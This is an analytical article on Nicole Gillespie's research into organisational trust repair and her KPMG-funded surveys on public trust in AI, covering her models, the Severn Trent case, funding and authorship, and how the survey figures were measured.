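# Nicole Gillespie's research partnership with KPMG on organisational trust and trust in AI

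## What Gillespie means by trust and how organisations repair it

Nicole Gillespie is an organisational psychologist who holds the Chair in Trust at the University of Melbourne. KPMG is an international network of firms that sell auditing, tax and consulting services. Its Australian firm has supported her professorship, first at the University of Queensland and then at Melbourne, and has published guides and surveys with her, mostly about trust in artificial intelligence. She was interested in trust before that work began. According to Melbourne Business School's profile, *Nicole Gillespie*, she concentrates on settings where trust is under strain, and many of her best-known studies deal with fraud, redundancies and other trouble at work.

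### Trust and three things close to it

Gillespie defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, based on positive expectations of that party's intentions or behaviour. The definition is common in her field. Gustafsson, Gillespie and colleagues (2020) take it from a 1998 article by the management scholar Denise Rousseau and three co-authors in their paper *Preserving Organizational Trust During Disruption*. Gillespie gave everyday examples in *Trust unveiled*, an episode of the Seriously Social podcast, such as telling a colleague something sensitive or placing an elderly parent in an aged care home. In each case someone could get hurt, but people go ahead because they expect the other party to treat them well.

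Trustworthiness means the qualities that make the other party deserve trust. Gillespie uses the three qualities from a 1995 model by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman: ability (competence at the task), benevolence (real concern for the people affected) and integrity (keeping to principles such as honesty and fairness). People sometimes trust a party that lacks all three or withhold trust from one that has them.

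People can rely on a person or organisation without thinking well of them. British households cannot choose their water company, so they rely on it for drinking water whatever they think of it. Cohen (2021), in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, mentions software that photographs employees' screens at random, up to three times every ten minutes. A manager who installs it still relies on those employees to do the work. Confidence can come from checking. A shopkeeper who has counted the till herself doesn't need to trust the cashier about the total, and Gustafsson and colleagues note that complete certainty would make trust unnecessary. Reputation is what other people believe, so a clerk who knows that the sales figures are invented may distrust an employer whom everyone outside admires.

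### What makes a whole organisation trustworthy

Gillespie said in the podcast that people look for the same three qualities in a person and in an organisation, but draw on different evidence. Most patients trust a doctor they have never met because they trust the training, licensing and professional duties behind the title. She calls this presumptive trust and thinks it is powerful but fragile. People once trusted priests and banks almost automatically, but are now more inclined to ask for evidence.

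In *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, Gillespie and Dietz (2009) describe the evidence employees use to judge their own employer's trustworthiness. (Graham Dietz, of Durham University, co-wrote much of this work with Gillespie until his death in 2014.) They argue that an organisation displays trustworthiness only through its members, who act within arrangements that encourage some conduct and discourage other conduct. Four are internal: leadership and management practice; culture and climate; strategy; and structures, policies and processes. Two are external: the laws, regulators and professional bodies that constrain the organisation, and its public reputation. Employees take cues from all six. For instance, a disciplinary procedure that managers apply consistently suggests integrity, while a strategy that sacrifices safety to cut costs suggests a lack of benevolence, whatever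 the organisation's official values.

The same components help explain failures. Gillespie and Dietz define an organisation-level failure as one or more incidents, caused by the action or neglect of people acting for the organisation, that could harm a stakeholder and are serious enough to threaten the organisation's legitimacy. They think such failures always have several causes. Nick Leeson's trading destroyed Barings Bank, but the bank's culture, strategy, management and controls all gave him the opportunity. They argue that only the four internal components contribute directly to a failure, because all firms in a sector face the same external conditions but not all of them fail.

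### How repair works

Much of the earlier research on trust repair came from experiments with one offender, one victim and a single response, usually an apology or a denial. Peter Kim and colleagues found in 2004 that apologies work better than denials after a lapse of competence, but denials work better after a lapse of integrity. Gillespie and Dietz doubt that this applies to organisations. Employees have inside knowledge that a laboratory subject lacks, the failure is often public, and the organisation is by definition at least partly responsible, so a denial is likely to fail.

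Their own model has two mechanisms. Distrust regulation uses controls, monitoring, sanctions and changed incentives to remove the causes of the failure and keep people from repeating it. Trustworthiness demonstration gives people positive grounds for trust through an apology, compensation and new commitments that the organisation keeps. Both are needed because people who stop expecting harm from an organisation do not necessarily expect good from it.

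Gillespie and Dietz predict that demonstration is more effective after a failure of ability, and that constraint is more effective after a failure of integrity or benevolence. Good performance is strong evidence of ability, since incompetent people cannot produce it at will, but honest behaviour is much weaker evidence of integrity, since dishonest people also behave honestly when it suits them. They also expect controls to restore more trust if the organisation adopts them voluntarily, because employees can attribute compliance with government-imposed controls to fear of penalties.

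One part of an organisation can undermine repairs to another. An ethics course achieves little while managers reward people for hitting targets by any means, and employees who have just had a shock look hard for such contradictions. Gillespie and Dietz say an organisation has congruence when all its components give the same signal, and they think trust will not rise appreciably until congruence reaches a certain level.

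### Severn Trent Water, stage by stage

The model divides repair into four stages: immediate response, diagnosis, reforming interventions and evaluation. Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey (2014), in *Organizational Reintegration and Trust Repair After an Integrity Violation*, applied it to Severn Trent Water, a British utility where two successive boards handled two scandals in opposite ways. The company served about four million households and businesses. The regulator, Ofwat, set the company's maximum prices using performance data from the company, and some of the data it supplied between 2000 and 2005 was false. In May 2004 an employee reported that his bosses had told him to manipulate figures on leakage and bad debts.

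Under the model's first stage, an organisation should promptly acknowledge the problem, express regret, promise a full investigation and stop any continuing harm. An apology that accepts blame comes later, once the organisation knows the causes. The old board publicly denied the allegations. A senior finance manager oversaw the internal inquiry alongside the auditors who had just signed off the company's accounts, and one of the managers the whistleblower had accused led a disciplinary hearing against him. Ofwat received a heavily edited summary. The whistleblower then went to the *Mail on Sunday*, which in November 2004 reported an alleged £75 million fraud. Ofwat opened an investigation and later brought in the Serious Fraud Office.

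A new board took over in February 2005. A year later it learned of a second deception, in the customer relations department. This time the chief executive immediately agreed terms with Ofwat for an internal inquiry and promised to disclose everything the inquiry found.

Diagnosis, the second stage, has to be accurate, open and well timed, because rushing it gets the causes wrong and delaying it leaves room for rumour. The new inquiry team held thirty interviews over six months, and independent assessors helped validate the findings. The team found written instructions for distorting performance data, which also told staff to replace the fraudulent procedure manuals with the official ones if an inspector came. The company immediately gave these documents to Ofwat. In its final report, the team looked beyond the faulty procedures on which Ofwat had concentrated and blamed weak leadership, bad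 cultural values and poor oversight by the parent company.

In the model, reform begins with an apology that accepts responsibility and an offer of reparation. Severn Trent apologised "unreservedly" and volunteered £10.6 million in refunds to customers. In 2008 it accepted a £35.8 million fine from Ofwat, pleaded guilty to two criminal charges and paid a further £2 million without appeal. It tightened financial controls, tied each board member to a set of performance indicators and trained staff in ethics. Senior managers toured the sites to talk to employees in groups of fifty. When the chief executive asked whether anyone could look him in the eye and say that they always followed procedure exactly, nobody could.

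Gillespie and Dietz consider the fourth stage, evaluation, helpful but not essential. The company ranked in the top quarter of its industry on three of nine comparable indicators during the main scandal years, 2005 to 2008, and on eight of nine in the following two years. In 2009 it won the industry's Utility of the Year award.

The contrast between the boards suggests that denial is a poor response, at least where proof of guilt exists. Under the model, an organisation should blame itself, but the new board's apologies kept pointing to the previous regime. Gillespie and colleagues describe this acceptance of responsibility as "once removed", and think it helped because employees could admit what had happened without feeling personally disgraced. When Ofwat's fine arrived in 2008, the company did not give its staff a full account of the case, and according to its general counsel they were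 glad to move on. The three researchers used the case to add to the theory. They propose that after a failure of integrity, it helps to replace the top managers and rebuild an identity that employees can take pride in, and that new rules will not be enough without a change of culture.

The culture did not extend to every business in the group. In 2010 the Drinking Water Inspectorate found fabricated results at a sister business's laboratory, and in 2012 the parent company agreed to sell that business after criticism from Ofwat.

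### Preventing failure and preserving trust

Hurley, Gillespie and colleagues (2013), in *Designing Trustworthy Organizations*, wrote for managers and gave more attention to prevention. They observe that breaches of trust are predictable where parts of an organisation work against each other, though companies often blame "rogue employees". One common cause is a strategy or culture that serves one group of stakeholders at the expense of others. Severn Trent's old board did this when it protected profits and the managers who were implicated, to the detriment of the whistleblower, the regulator and the customers. The 2013 article also shortened repair to three stages: investigation, organisational reform and evaluation. It required evaluation, which had been optional in the 2009 model.

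Sometimes trust comes under threat before anyone has broken it. Gustafsson and colleagues studied four organisations that faced steep cuts after the global financial crisis. They held interviews and focus groups with 94 people, more than three quarters of whom were not managers. Trust held in a retailer, an engineering company and a city council, but collapsed in a central government department.

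The researchers trace the difference to three practices. Managers in the first three organisations explained why things had to change and connected the future to the organisation's past ("cognitive bridging"). They made time for people's distress ("emotional embodying"), and they gave staff a say under rules that applied to everyone ("inclusive enacting"). At the engineering company, for example, staff of every rank took a 25 per cent pay cut with shorter hours, and union officials checked the scoring that decided redundancies. At the government department, senior managers decided centrally and brought in consultants for the difficult parts, while some line managers bent the rating system to favour their own teams.

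Each organisation had built trust on something different, so these cases don't yield a single method for preserving it. The employee-owned retailer had built trust on a founding principle about its employees' happiness, and the engineering company on good relations between managers and unions in each plant. Managers preserved trust by recognising that foundation and adapting it. They also saw themselves as guardians of the organisation first and agents of change second.

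The best statistical evidence in Gillespie's work for the value of trust concerns teams. De Jong, Dirks and Gillespie (2016), in *Trust and team performance*, pooled 112 independent studies covering 7,763 teams and found a correlation of .30 between trust among team members and the team's performance. This means that 9 per cent of the variation in performance goes along with variation in trust. The link remained after controlling for trust in the team's leader and for past performance, so it is unlikely to be just the goodwill that follows success. Its strength varied with how much members depended on one another's work and how much they differed in authority and skill.

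There are reasons to treat the figure with caution. *Trust and performance in business teams* (2020) criticises the analysis for treating teams, firms, school districts and schools as equivalent, and *Measuring team trust*, a review of the research, counted 46 different measures in use. Trust among teammates also differs from trust in an employer. The result supports the view that trust is useful at work, but it does not show whether the four stages restore it.

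### Being trustworthy and looking trustworthy

The propositions in the 2009 model all treat employees' perceptions of their organisation's trustworthiness as the outcome. By that measure, a firm that deceived its staff into thinking it trustworthy would have repaired their trust. Some of the interventions Gillespie and Dietz list, such as branding and marketing, would also work for a firm that had not reformed. Their 2011 report for the Institute of Business Ethics likewise offers strategies for a "resilient reputation" for trustworthiness.

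They require accuracy and transparency throughout the repair process, and they reject "duplicitous impression management" as ineffective because some employees know what really happened and talk. Distrust regulation also requires actual changes to controls and incentives, which are hard to fake to the people who work under them. In the Seriously Social episode, Gillespie cited the Australian financial company AMP, whose cover-up, she said, was worse than its original failure.

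This is an argument that deception tends to backfire, which is a weaker claim than that successful deception would not count as repair. It also depends on how much the audience can find out. Severn Trent Water misled its regulator for years before an insider took his evidence to a newspaper, and its customers knew even less than the regulator did. The 2014 study partly addresses this problem by using conduct, such as leakage and the handling of complaints, as some of its evidence of recovery. But Ofwat relied on the water companies for performance data and could not audit it all, so part of that evidence came through the same reporting that the company had earlier used to mislead it.

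A related worry is that trust mainly serves managers. Gustafsson and colleagues accept that it can be "a source of managerial power", and report that managers at the retailer and the council appealed to shared values to win staff support for the cuts. They reply that employees can withdraw their trust, as some at the council did when the new jobs took no account of their skills. This is partly right, but an employee who fears redundancy may have little power to act on her distrust.

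### How much surviving organisations can show

Most of the evidence for the repair model comes from organisations that tried to recover and survived long enough to be studied. The case studies Gillespie and Dietz published in 2012 include Siemens, Mattel, Toyota and BAE Systems. The 2013 article draws on companies from *Fortune*'s "Most Admired" list and on 30 organisations that had attempted repair "with varying degrees of success", which is better evidence than successes alone. To show that the four stages cause recovery, researchers would also need to study organisations that followed them and collapsed, and organisations that denied everything and still recovered.

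Severn Trent is a poor case for studying either, because its customers could not leave and its share price dropped significantly only once, after Ofwat published its interim findings, and recovered within seven days. The comparison between the company's two boards is the strongest part of the study. But when the new board took over, the press had already exposed the company and Ofwat was already investigating it, so the new board had less to gain from denial than the old one.

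The sources are also narrow. Gillespie and colleagues interviewed five senior managers and one union official after the events, and did not interview the whistleblower. They had no direct measure of trust before and after the scandal. The closest measure for employees was the company's own engagement score, which rose by 6 per cent in 2008–09 and then fell back to its 2006–07 level, so it gives thin support to a model about employees. The researchers acknowledge the monopoly, the reliance on hindsight, the small sample and the indirect measures, but say they checked the interviews against internal documents and 241 press reports. They recommend comparing several cases.

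The study of trust under disruption includes a failure, but it also has survivorship bias. A manager at the retailer reported that trust scores in the staff survey rose in the year the company made a significant number of people redundant, but those people would no longer have been filling in the survey. Gustafsson and colleagues recommend following organisations over time, partly to capture the views of employees who leave.

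In 2009, Gillespie and Dietz suggested stronger tests, including experiments and comparisons of firms in one sector after a shared scandal. Some later research has moved beyond single cases. The University of Queensland's page *Professor Nicole Gillespie* lists a 2021 review she wrote with Tiina Kähkönen and two others, covering twenty years of empirical research on repairing employees' trust. Kähkönen later developed a scale that measures among employees how well an organisation's repair practices have worked, a measure the Severn Trent study lacked. She developed the scale using a review, a case study with 22 informants and a survey of 383 people.

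## KPMG's funding of the chair and its role in the research

Gillespie had published most of her research on trust repair before KPMG began to support her. KPMG's competitor PwC had supported her work earlier. It sponsored the reports she wrote for the Institute of Business Ethics, according to her University of Queensland profile. KPMG later funded a professorship.

### The Queensland chair

The University of Queensland's business school announced the KPMG Chair in Organisational Trust, with Gillespie as its first holder, in late 2018. The announcement is undated, but it appears directly above an item from 18 September in the university's news list. The formal partnership began in 2019, according to the university's *Trust issues* (2021).

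The higher education newsletter Campus Morning Mail reported in *Cogin gets the engagement wheels turning at UoQ* that KPMG had agreed to fund the chair for three years, along with a postdoctoral researcher and two PhD researchers. The university announced no sum. Three years from 2019 would have ended in about 2022, but the chair's grant also helped pay for a survey Gillespie's team ran late that year. KPMG may have extended the funding, or some of the original money may have been left.

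Julie Cogin, the school's dean, explained the timing by citing "the recent Royal Commissions", which she said had exposed widespread breaches of trust. Royal commissions are public inquiries that can compel evidence. One was then investigating misconduct in Australian banks. Alison Kitchen, KPMG Australia's chairman, said in the same University of Queensland announcement that trust had come up in nearly every meeting of her first year in the role. She wanted research that businesses could put into practice. Gillespie said part of her job would be to bring existing research to the public and give companies clear guidelines.

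The announcement also introduced a project on trust in the digital age. Gillespie said that artificial intelligence and technologies such as blockchain were changing how trust works and creating problems of privacy, security and human rights. The partnership therefore included AI from the start, about four years before ChatGPT's release.

KPMG already had a business interest in the subject. Taurian reported in 2018, in *KPMG Australia moves into new advisory space*, that the firm had set up a social media advisory group partly because public trust in corporations was declining. Kitchen had named trust as a headline issue KPMG was tackling with its large clients that year. The companies that needed the research were also potential customers, though this doesn't make her stated reasons insincere.

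### The move to Melbourne

Gillespie now holds a joint appointment at Melbourne Business School and the University of Melbourne's Faculty of Business and Economics. According to the university's undated welcome page, *Meet our new Chair of Trust, Nicole Gillespie*, her duties include academic leadership on organisational trust, with a focus on AI, a research programme "in collaboration with industry partner KPMG Australia", and mentoring early-career researchers. She published the 2023 survey from Queensland and the next one from Melbourne in April 2025, so she moved between the two.

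Gillespie was the KPMG Chair in Organisational Trust at Queensland, but the University of Melbourne's *Prof Nicole Gillespie* lists her as Chair of Trust. The funding arrangement may also have changed. KPMG funded the Queensland chair, while Melbourne describes the firm as a partner in her research and does not say whether it pays any of her salary. Melbourne has announced neither a sum nor an end date. Melbourne Business School credits Gillespie and her collaborators with more than $12 million in government and industry funding over her career, but does not say how much came from KPMG.

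### Who writes the reports

The joint reports include practical guides for organisations and surveys of public opinion, and KPMG has had a larger part in writing the guides. Gillespie wrote the first, KPMG Australia's *Trustworthy by design* (2019), with Rita Fentener van Vlissingen, an associate director in the firm's human rights consulting practice. It adapts the model of organisations that Gillespie had developed with Dietz and others into questions for executives and boards. It changes "benevolence" to "humanity" and makes products and services one of six elements that a company should design to be trustworthy.

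Two reports followed in late 2020. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis, 2020) presented a survey of Australians. All three authors worked at the University of Queensland, and five KPMG staff advised them. Three of those advisers then joined Gillespie and Curtis in writing *Achieving Trustworthy AI* (Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues, 2020), a guide to practices for organisations that use AI, published a month later. At least nine of the 18 people interviewed for the guide also worked for KPMG.

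KPMG's role in the 2023 survey is less clear. *Trust in artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2023) has five names in its citation but lists only four people as Queensland researchers. The fifth, Ali Akbari, was KPMG Australia's artificial intelligence capability lead in 2020, so he was probably a KPMG author. Kitchen, who had announced the chair while chairman of KPMG, was one of the survey's advisers.

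The 2025 survey report, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), has five authors, all at Melbourne and none from KPMG. They thank an advisory group of 18 without giving affiliations. Three of its members are listed elsewhere in the report as KPMG contacts, and two more worked at KPMG in 2020. They separately thank outside experts, including Akbari.

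| Report | University authors | KPMG authors | Other KPMG involvement |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| KPMG Australia, 2019 guide | 1 | 1 | Chairman's foreword |
| Lockey and colleagues, 2020 survey | 3 | 0 | Five advisers |
| Gillespie and colleagues, 2020 guide | 2 | 3 | Chairman's foreword and at least nine interviewees |
| Gillespie and colleagues, 2023 survey | 4 | Probably 1 | Advisers, including the chairman |
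| Gillespie and colleagues, 2025 survey | 5 | 0 | At least three members of the advisory group |

The guides are openly joint work, so their advice is best read as partly KPMG's. Any claim of independence can therefore apply only to the surveys.

### Who pays for the reports and who owns them

The credits of the 2020 survey list KPMG's advisers but no funder. According to the University of Queensland's *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, the money for the 2023 survey came from the grant for the KPMG chair and an Australian Government Research Support Package grant to the university's AI Collaboratory. For the 2025 survey, Gillespie and colleagues cite the research partnership attached to the Melbourne chair, and funding from KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne.

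The 2025 list of funders drops the Australian Government and adds KPMG International, the English company with which the network's national firms are affiliated. The survey also grew from 17 countries to 47. Neither disclosure gives amounts, so KPMG could have paid for a modest part of the 2025 survey or for nearly all of it.

KPMG alone holds the copyright in the 2019 guide, even though Gillespie is its first author. The firm and the University of Queensland each claim copyright in the two reports from 2020, and KPMG and the University of Melbourne do the same for the 2025 survey. Under its licence, anyone may copy and adapt the 2025 survey for non-commercial purposes if they credit it and share the result on the same terms. As an owner, KPMG does not need the licence and is not bound by those restrictions.

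The universities have web pages about the surveys, and KPMG presents the 2023 results on its website. KPMG also uses the findings in material about its services. In a short guide to building trust in AI, KPMG (2025) cites the latest survey and says the advice draws on its experience of "supporting clients with their AI programmes".

### What "independent" covers

Gillespie and Lockey led the "design, conduct, data collection, analysis, and reporting" of the 2025 survey, according to its credits. Gillespie and colleagues say they took advice while "maintaining independence over the conduct and reporting of the research". The University of Queensland made a similar statement about who led the 2023 survey. These assurances are meaningful but cover some stages of the work better than others.

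The choice of topic was part of the arrangement with KPMG. The announcement of the chair included the digital trust project, and Gillespie's job at Melbourne includes research with KPMG, so she does not choose her subjects entirely alone. It is not clear who first suggested AI, and Gillespie could well have chosen it without KPMG, since it was becoming more important in her field anyway.

The university team led the survey design, and others commented on it. Gillespie and colleagues received "extensive feedback" on the 2025 questionnaire from academic and industry experts, and piloted it with groups of 751 and 793 people. They also consulted experts before choosing which uses of AI to ask about. Such consultation is good practice in survey research, but it also gave KPMG's people on the advisory group an opportunity to influence the questions. The researchers have not published which suggestions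 they accepted.

The claim is strongest for the analysis, because the credits list no role for KPMG in it and nothing in the published results suggests that the firm changed any numbers.

It is unclear from the credits and the universities' announcements whether KPMG may read drafts, request changes or delay a report. Research contracts often settle such matters, and a right to comment within thirty days gives a sponsor far less control than a right to stop publication. The word "reporting" in the independence statement suggests that the academics had the final say over the text, but it does not show who controlled the timing of publication.

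KPMG was openly involved in promoting the research. When the 2023 survey came out, James Mabbott, the partner in charge of KPMG Futures, presented its findings to the technology press and said that Australians expected an independent AI regulator. The headline of iTnews' *Better regulation needed to drive trust in AI* attributed the call for regulation to KPMG and did not mention the university. In another iTnews feature, *How governments and businesses can build trust in and realise the potential*, a KPMG spokesman described how quickly companies were adopting AI before the article introduced the framework from the 2020 guide.

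### Why KPMG's business matters

KPMG's role could be a concern because the firm sells help with AI and the joint reports recommend the kind of help it sells. A sponsor can also shape a study's questions without interfering with the data.

KPMG almost certainly sells such help. According to the International Accounting Bulletin, a growing share of its global revenue of about A$57 billion comes from advisory work related to AI. In its own paper on AI governance, KPMG (2024) recommends fairness audits and thorough testing. The KPMG contacts in the 2025 survey include a "Global Trusted AI Transformation Leader". In the 2020 guide, Andrew Yates, who then ran KPMG Australia's audit, assurance and risk consulting division, praised AI for helping to compensate bank customers after the royal commission. "Without it, we couldn't do the work", he said, apparently referring to KPMG's work for banks.

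The reports recommend governance and assurance. Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues advise organisations to "seek independent assurance" of their AI systems and call it one of the main ways to increase trust in AI. In the 2025 survey, four in five people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if assurance mechanisms were in place, and Gillespie and colleagues conclude that organisations can build trust by investing in these mechanisms. But a company could follow much of this advice without hiring KPMG. The mechanisms in the survey include human oversight and staff training as well as third-party checks, and the 2020 guide recommends giving the communities affected by an AI system a place on the body that reviews it. The reports also call for better regulation and public education.

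The best evidence for the remaining premise, about sponsorship in general, comes from medicine. In a 2017 Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined studies that compared drug and device research by source of funding. Manufacturer-funded research was about a third more likely than other research to reach favourable conclusions. The usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference, which leaves choices such as what to compare and how to describe the results as possible explanations.

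Those figures do not apply to opinion surveys. A drug trial's sponsor makes money if the drug succeeds, whereas KPMG has no obvious stake in whether 40 or 50 per cent of Australians trust AI. But the mechanism could still apply, because researchers can ask whether independent checks would make people trust AI more without asking whether they would trust an accounting firm to do the checking. The result would suit a firm that sells checks even if every answer was genuine.

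A sponsor can also influence how research defines the problem. Mabbott has called trust "the flywheel around which adoption and uptake will accelerate", and the 2020 guide warns that public suspicion will slow the advance of AI. If adoption is the goal, low trust looks like an obstacle, but it could also be a sensible response to systems that don't yet deserve trust. The joint reports allow for this second view. The 2019 guide warns that unwarranted trust can lead to harm, and Gillespie and colleagues suggested in 2025 that falling trust may reflect a more realistic view of what AI can do.

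### How good the reply is

Gillespie's side has three good answers: academics led the surveys, they published their methods, and the findings are often uncomfortable for business.

Academic leadership matters because a biased survey would damage Gillespie and Lockey's reputations among other researchers. The 2025 report also explains how the team selected countries, recruited respondents and translated the questions, with appendices on the samples and statistics. Readers can use these details to check for an unrepresentative sample or a misleading comparison, but they are less useful for detecting a question that the team considered and dropped.

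The partnership has published findings that are uncomfortable for business. In the 2020 survey, only 24 per cent of Australians had high or complete confidence in commercial organisations to develop and use AI, and 76 per cent believed these organisations innovate with AI for financial gain rather than for the good of society. Lockey and colleagues published both figures in a report with KPMG's name on it. In 2025, almost half of employees who used AI at work admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies.

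These results show that KPMG did not insist on good news about business. They are weaker evidence that its interests had no effect, because KPMG can benefit from bad news about its clients. A company has more reason to pay for advice if it learns that the public distrusts it and that its staff are uploading confidential files to chatbots. A better test would be a finding that hurt KPMG's own sales, for instance that outside assurance makes no difference to trust or that people doubt the firms that provide it.

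The published evidence gives good reason to accept the surveys' figures and some reason to be careful with their recommendations, especially those about assurance. The partners could settle much of the remaining doubt by publishing their research agreement, the amounts KPMG pays and the advisers' comments on the questionnaire. Gillespie's view that voluntary controls restore more trust than imposed ones suggests a reason to publish these voluntarily.

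### KPMG's staff and the AI exam

KPMG's Australian firm fined a partner A$10,000 for using AI to cheat in a test on a course about using AI, and had caught more than two dozen staff using it in internal exams, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026). KPMG Australia (2021) had already disclosed a US$450,000 penalty from an American audit regulator over earlier misconduct in internal tests. The AI case is relevant to KPMG's authority as an adviser on responsible AI because its own rules and training did not prevent the cheating, although its monitoring did detect the partner. The case does not affect the accuracy of the surveys, which university researchers ran. If anything, it illustrates their finding that employees often break the rules on AI.

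## How the joint reports define and measure trust in AI

The joint reports started from research on organisations. *Trustworthy by design* (2019) adapted Gillespie's organisational model for boards, and *Achieving Trustworthy AI* (2020) applied it to technology. An AI system has no concern for anyone, so customers who wonder whether a bank's lending software is fair have to look at the bank. They need to know who checks the software, who answers for its mistakes and whether anyone consulted the people it affects. This helps explain why the 2020 guide gives so much attention to governance.

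Gillespie's team has run four surveys measuring whether the public trusts AI. The first, in 2020, covered more than 2,500 Australians, and the second, in 2021, covered more than 6,000 people in Australia, Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. In both, most people were either unwilling to trust AI or undecided. The third covered more than 17,000 people in 17 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and found 61 per cent "wary", meaning unwilling or undecided. The fourth covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, and found 54 per cent wary. The team's web page on the surveys mentioned no fifth as of June 2026.

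Trust fell between the last two surveys when the team compared the same countries on matching questions, although the headline results seem to show it rising. One reason for the difference is that people in emerging economies trust AI much more, and those economies made up 17 of the 47 countries in the latest survey but only four of the 17 in the one before.

### Who answered in 2025

Dynata, which supplies panels of survey respondents, provided the sample. In each country, between 1,001 and 1,098 adults answered online in a local language or in English. Gillespie and colleagues matched the samples to official statistics on age, gender and region. One translator put the questionnaire into each language and another translated it back into English, so the team could catch changes of meaning. The team excluded people who rushed or failed its attention checks.

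The samples have gaps, which Gillespie and colleagues list in an appendix. People over 65 were underrepresented in eight countries' samples. In Slovenia they should have made up 27 per cent of the sample but made up only 11 per cent. Respondents in China, Egypt and Nigeria were more urban than their countries' populations.

Education is a bigger problem. University graduates made up 87 per cent of the Indian sample and 82 per cent of the Egyptian sample, compared with 31 per cent in Germany. Graduates trust AI more than other people do, so the survey probably overstates trust in India and Egypt. The differences between countries remained when the researchers controlled for age and education. This is good evidence that education alone doesn't explain them, but the published figure for India still doesn't represent all Indians. The researchers didn't control for income, even though people on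 high incomes were about twice as likely to trust AI as people on low incomes.

The global figures are close to a simple average of countries because each country had about a thousand respondents, so Estonia counts for about as much as India.

### From seven questions to "46 per cent willing to trust"

Each respondent read a definition of AI and a description of one use case, which the team assigned at random: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in human resources, or AI in general. Seven items measured trust, which Gillespie usually defines as willingness to accept vulnerability. People rated how willing they were to "rely on information or content provided by an AI system", to share information about themselves so that a system could do something for them, and to "trust AI systems". The seven-point scale ran from completely unwilling to completely willing, with "neither willing nor unwilling"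 in the middle.

To produce percentages, the researchers counted the bottom three points as unwilling, the midpoint as ambivalent and the top three as willing. By this count, 52 per cent of the people asked about healthcare AI were willing to trust it. The figure was 45 per cent for AI in general, 44 per cent for generative AI and 42 per cent for AI in human resources. The four groups were about equal in size, so about 46 per cent of all respondents were willing.

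Under this method, a person who is "somewhat willing" to trust AI counts the same as one who is completely willing, and a person with no view either way counts as wary. The average score for every use case was between 3.9 and 4.3, close to the middle of the scale. The survey's headline could as accurately have been that 65 per cent of people are either willing to trust AI or neutral.

The team measured trustworthiness separately, with nine items about what people expect of AI systems. Overall, 58 per cent of respondents saw AI as trustworthy. More believed in its ability, such as giving accurate output (65 per cent), than believed it was safe and ethical to use (52 per cent). The separate measure keeps Gillespie's distinction between trust and trustworthiness, although it uses "safe and ethical use" as a proxy for both benevolence and integrity.

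One score probably cannot cover both a chatbot and a hiring system. Someone who relies on a chatbot can usually check or ignore its answer. With a hiring system, the manager relies on the output, and the job applicant has no such choice. Most respondents were also guessing, since only 21 per cent of those asked about human resources AI and 18 per cent of those asked about healthcare AI reported any experience with it. The descriptions they were given may have encouraged favourable guesses. The healthcare description began with a system "used to improve the diagnosis of disease", which implies that the system works.

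Gillespie and colleagues accept that trust depends on what the AI is used for, and they publish the results for each use case. Random assignment makes comparisons between the cases valid, and healthcare AI was the most trusted in 42 of the 47 countries. The separate figures are therefore more useful than the combined one, which depends on which cases the researchers chose and would have been 44 per cent without healthcare.

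### What people reported

The main results look different once it is clear who answered each question and what the answers include.

| Result in the 2025 survey | All countries | Advanced economies | Emerging economies | Percentage of whom |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Willing to trust AI | 46 | 39 | 57 | All respondents |
| Use AI at least every few months | 66 | 58 | 80 | All respondents |
| Expect benefits from AI | 83 | 79 | 90 | All respondents |
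| Have experienced or observed benefits | 73 | 65 | 82 | People with experience of their use case |
| Think the benefits outweigh the risks | 42 | 38 | 50 | All respondents |
| Think current laws and safeguards are adequate | 43 | 37 | 55 | All respondents |
| Use AI at work at least every few months | 58 | 49 | 72 | Employees |

The researchers call the 66 per cent "regular" users, but this includes people who use AI only every few months. Only 38 per cent used it weekly or daily. The team asked about benefits only if people had experience with their assigned use case, so the 73 per cent who had seen benefits is a share of that group. Averaging the four use-case groups suggests that people with such experience were about 37 per cent of the sample, so roughly a quarter of all respondents reported benefits from the kind of AI they were asked about.

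Seventy per cent of respondents said that AI needs regulating, ranging from 48 per cent in India to 86 per cent in Finland, and 76 per cent wanted international rules. However, 83 per cent were unaware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country.

The workplace results come from 32,352 employees, of whom 73 per cent used AI at work at least a few times a year. Among those users, 57 per cent had hidden their use of AI or passed off its output as their own work, 66 per cent had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56 per cent had made mistakes because of it. These totals include people who had done so only "rarely". Excluding them lowers the figure for relying on unchecked output to 42 per cent and the figure for mistakes to 31 per cent. These figures are still high for self-reported conduct, and the researchers suspect that respondents under-reported it even though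 the survey was anonymous.

### Whether answers compare across countries

People in emerging economies were more willing to trust AI than people in advanced economies. In Nigeria, for example, 79 per cent were willing to trust it, compared with 25 per cent in Finland. This gap is one of the hardest results to interpret. Back-translation helps to ensure that both groups read the same question, but it can't show that they use the scale in the same way, because people in some cultures more readily pick the ends of a scale or agree with survey statements.

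Researchers often test for measurement invariance, which means checking whether survey items relate to one another and to the underlying attitude in the same way in each country. Gillespie and colleagues report in their methods appendix that their scales were reliable, but they don't mention a test of measurement invariance there.

The results give some evidence that people in emerging economies were not just agreeing with everything. If they had been, they would also have reported more concern about risks and more support for regulation. Concern was almost the same in the two groups, at 79 per cent in advanced economies and 78 per cent in emerging ones, and India had the lowest support for regulation of any country. The researchers also cite a survey by Ipsos and Google that found more positive attitudes in emerging economies. The difference between the two groups seems likely to be real,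 but its size is uncertain, and small differences in the ranking of countries probably mean little.

### The fall in trust since 2022

In the 17 countries that took part in both surveys, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52 per cent in 2022 to 43 per cent in 2024. The share who saw AI as trustworthy fell from 63 to 56 per cent, and the share who were worried about it rose from 49 to 62 per cent. To make the comparison fair, the team recalculated its figures from questions that were the same or nearly the same in both surveys. It left out generative AI, which it had not asked about in 2022.

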